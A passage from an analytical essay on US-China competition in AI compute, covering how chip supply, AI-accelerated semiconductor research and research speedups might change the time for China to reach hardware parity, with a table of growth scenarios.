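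More chips let researchers run more experiments, which help them find better algorithms. A laboratory with barely enough chips for a model's final training run will therefore tend to fall behind in developing algorithms for its next model.

Companies also need chips to serve their users, and AI agents increase that need because they can work on a task for hours. If both countries had the same model and used the same share of their computing power to run it, American firms could run five to eight times as many copies. Once those copies do research or military planning, their number matters as well as their quality. CSIS's threshold is a reasonable test of whether China can build a leading model, but a poor test of how much China can do with it.

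A country with more chips will not necessarily use them well. Anthropic itself warns that China could make up for slightly weaker models by adopting them faster across its economy and armed forces.

### Could AI widen the hardware gap?

Anthropic expects advanced models to speed up semiconductor research and development, so that a lead in AI widens the lead in other technologies. It offers no measurements to support this. AI Futures Project leaves automated hardware research out of its model, although some of its forecasters adjust their predictions to account for it.

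Chip design should benefit first, because engineers do most of it on computers. Manufacturing is harder to speed up. A foundry has to process real wafers to learn whether a change improves yield, and engineers have to run an EUV light source for months to show that it is reliable.

The American side would begin with better models, more chips to run them on, and the production data of TSMC and ASML. But China might gain more from each improvement in AI, because it is trying to solve problems that companies elsewhere have already solved. AI could supply some of the expertise China lacks, though probably not the tacit knowledge behind EUV mirrors and light sources.

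The effect on parity depends on which side speeds up. These examples start from a 25-fold gap in output, with China already growing faster:

| Effect of AI | China's yearly growth | American yearly growth | Time to parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2× | 1.5× | 11.2 years |
| Both sides make two years' progress in one | 4× | 2.25× | 5.6 years |
| Only the American side speeds up | 2× | 2× | never |
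| Only China speeds up | 3× | 1.5× | 4.6 years |

If AI helped both sides equally, China would reach parity sooner, because AI would speed up a process that already favoured China. The American side would need to benefit more than China to keep its lead.

If Chinese AI were seven months behind American AI, Chinese engineers would soon have AI about as good as their American rivals had used, leaving little time for a hardware advantage to build up. A two-year lag would leave much more time. The same lag would also matter more if AI sped up AI research. If research became three times as fast, seven months would contain 21 months of progress at the old rate. On the AI Futures dates, this speedup could begin before China has EUV machines in volume production, so parity dates that extend today's growth rates into the 2040s could be wrong by many years in either direction.
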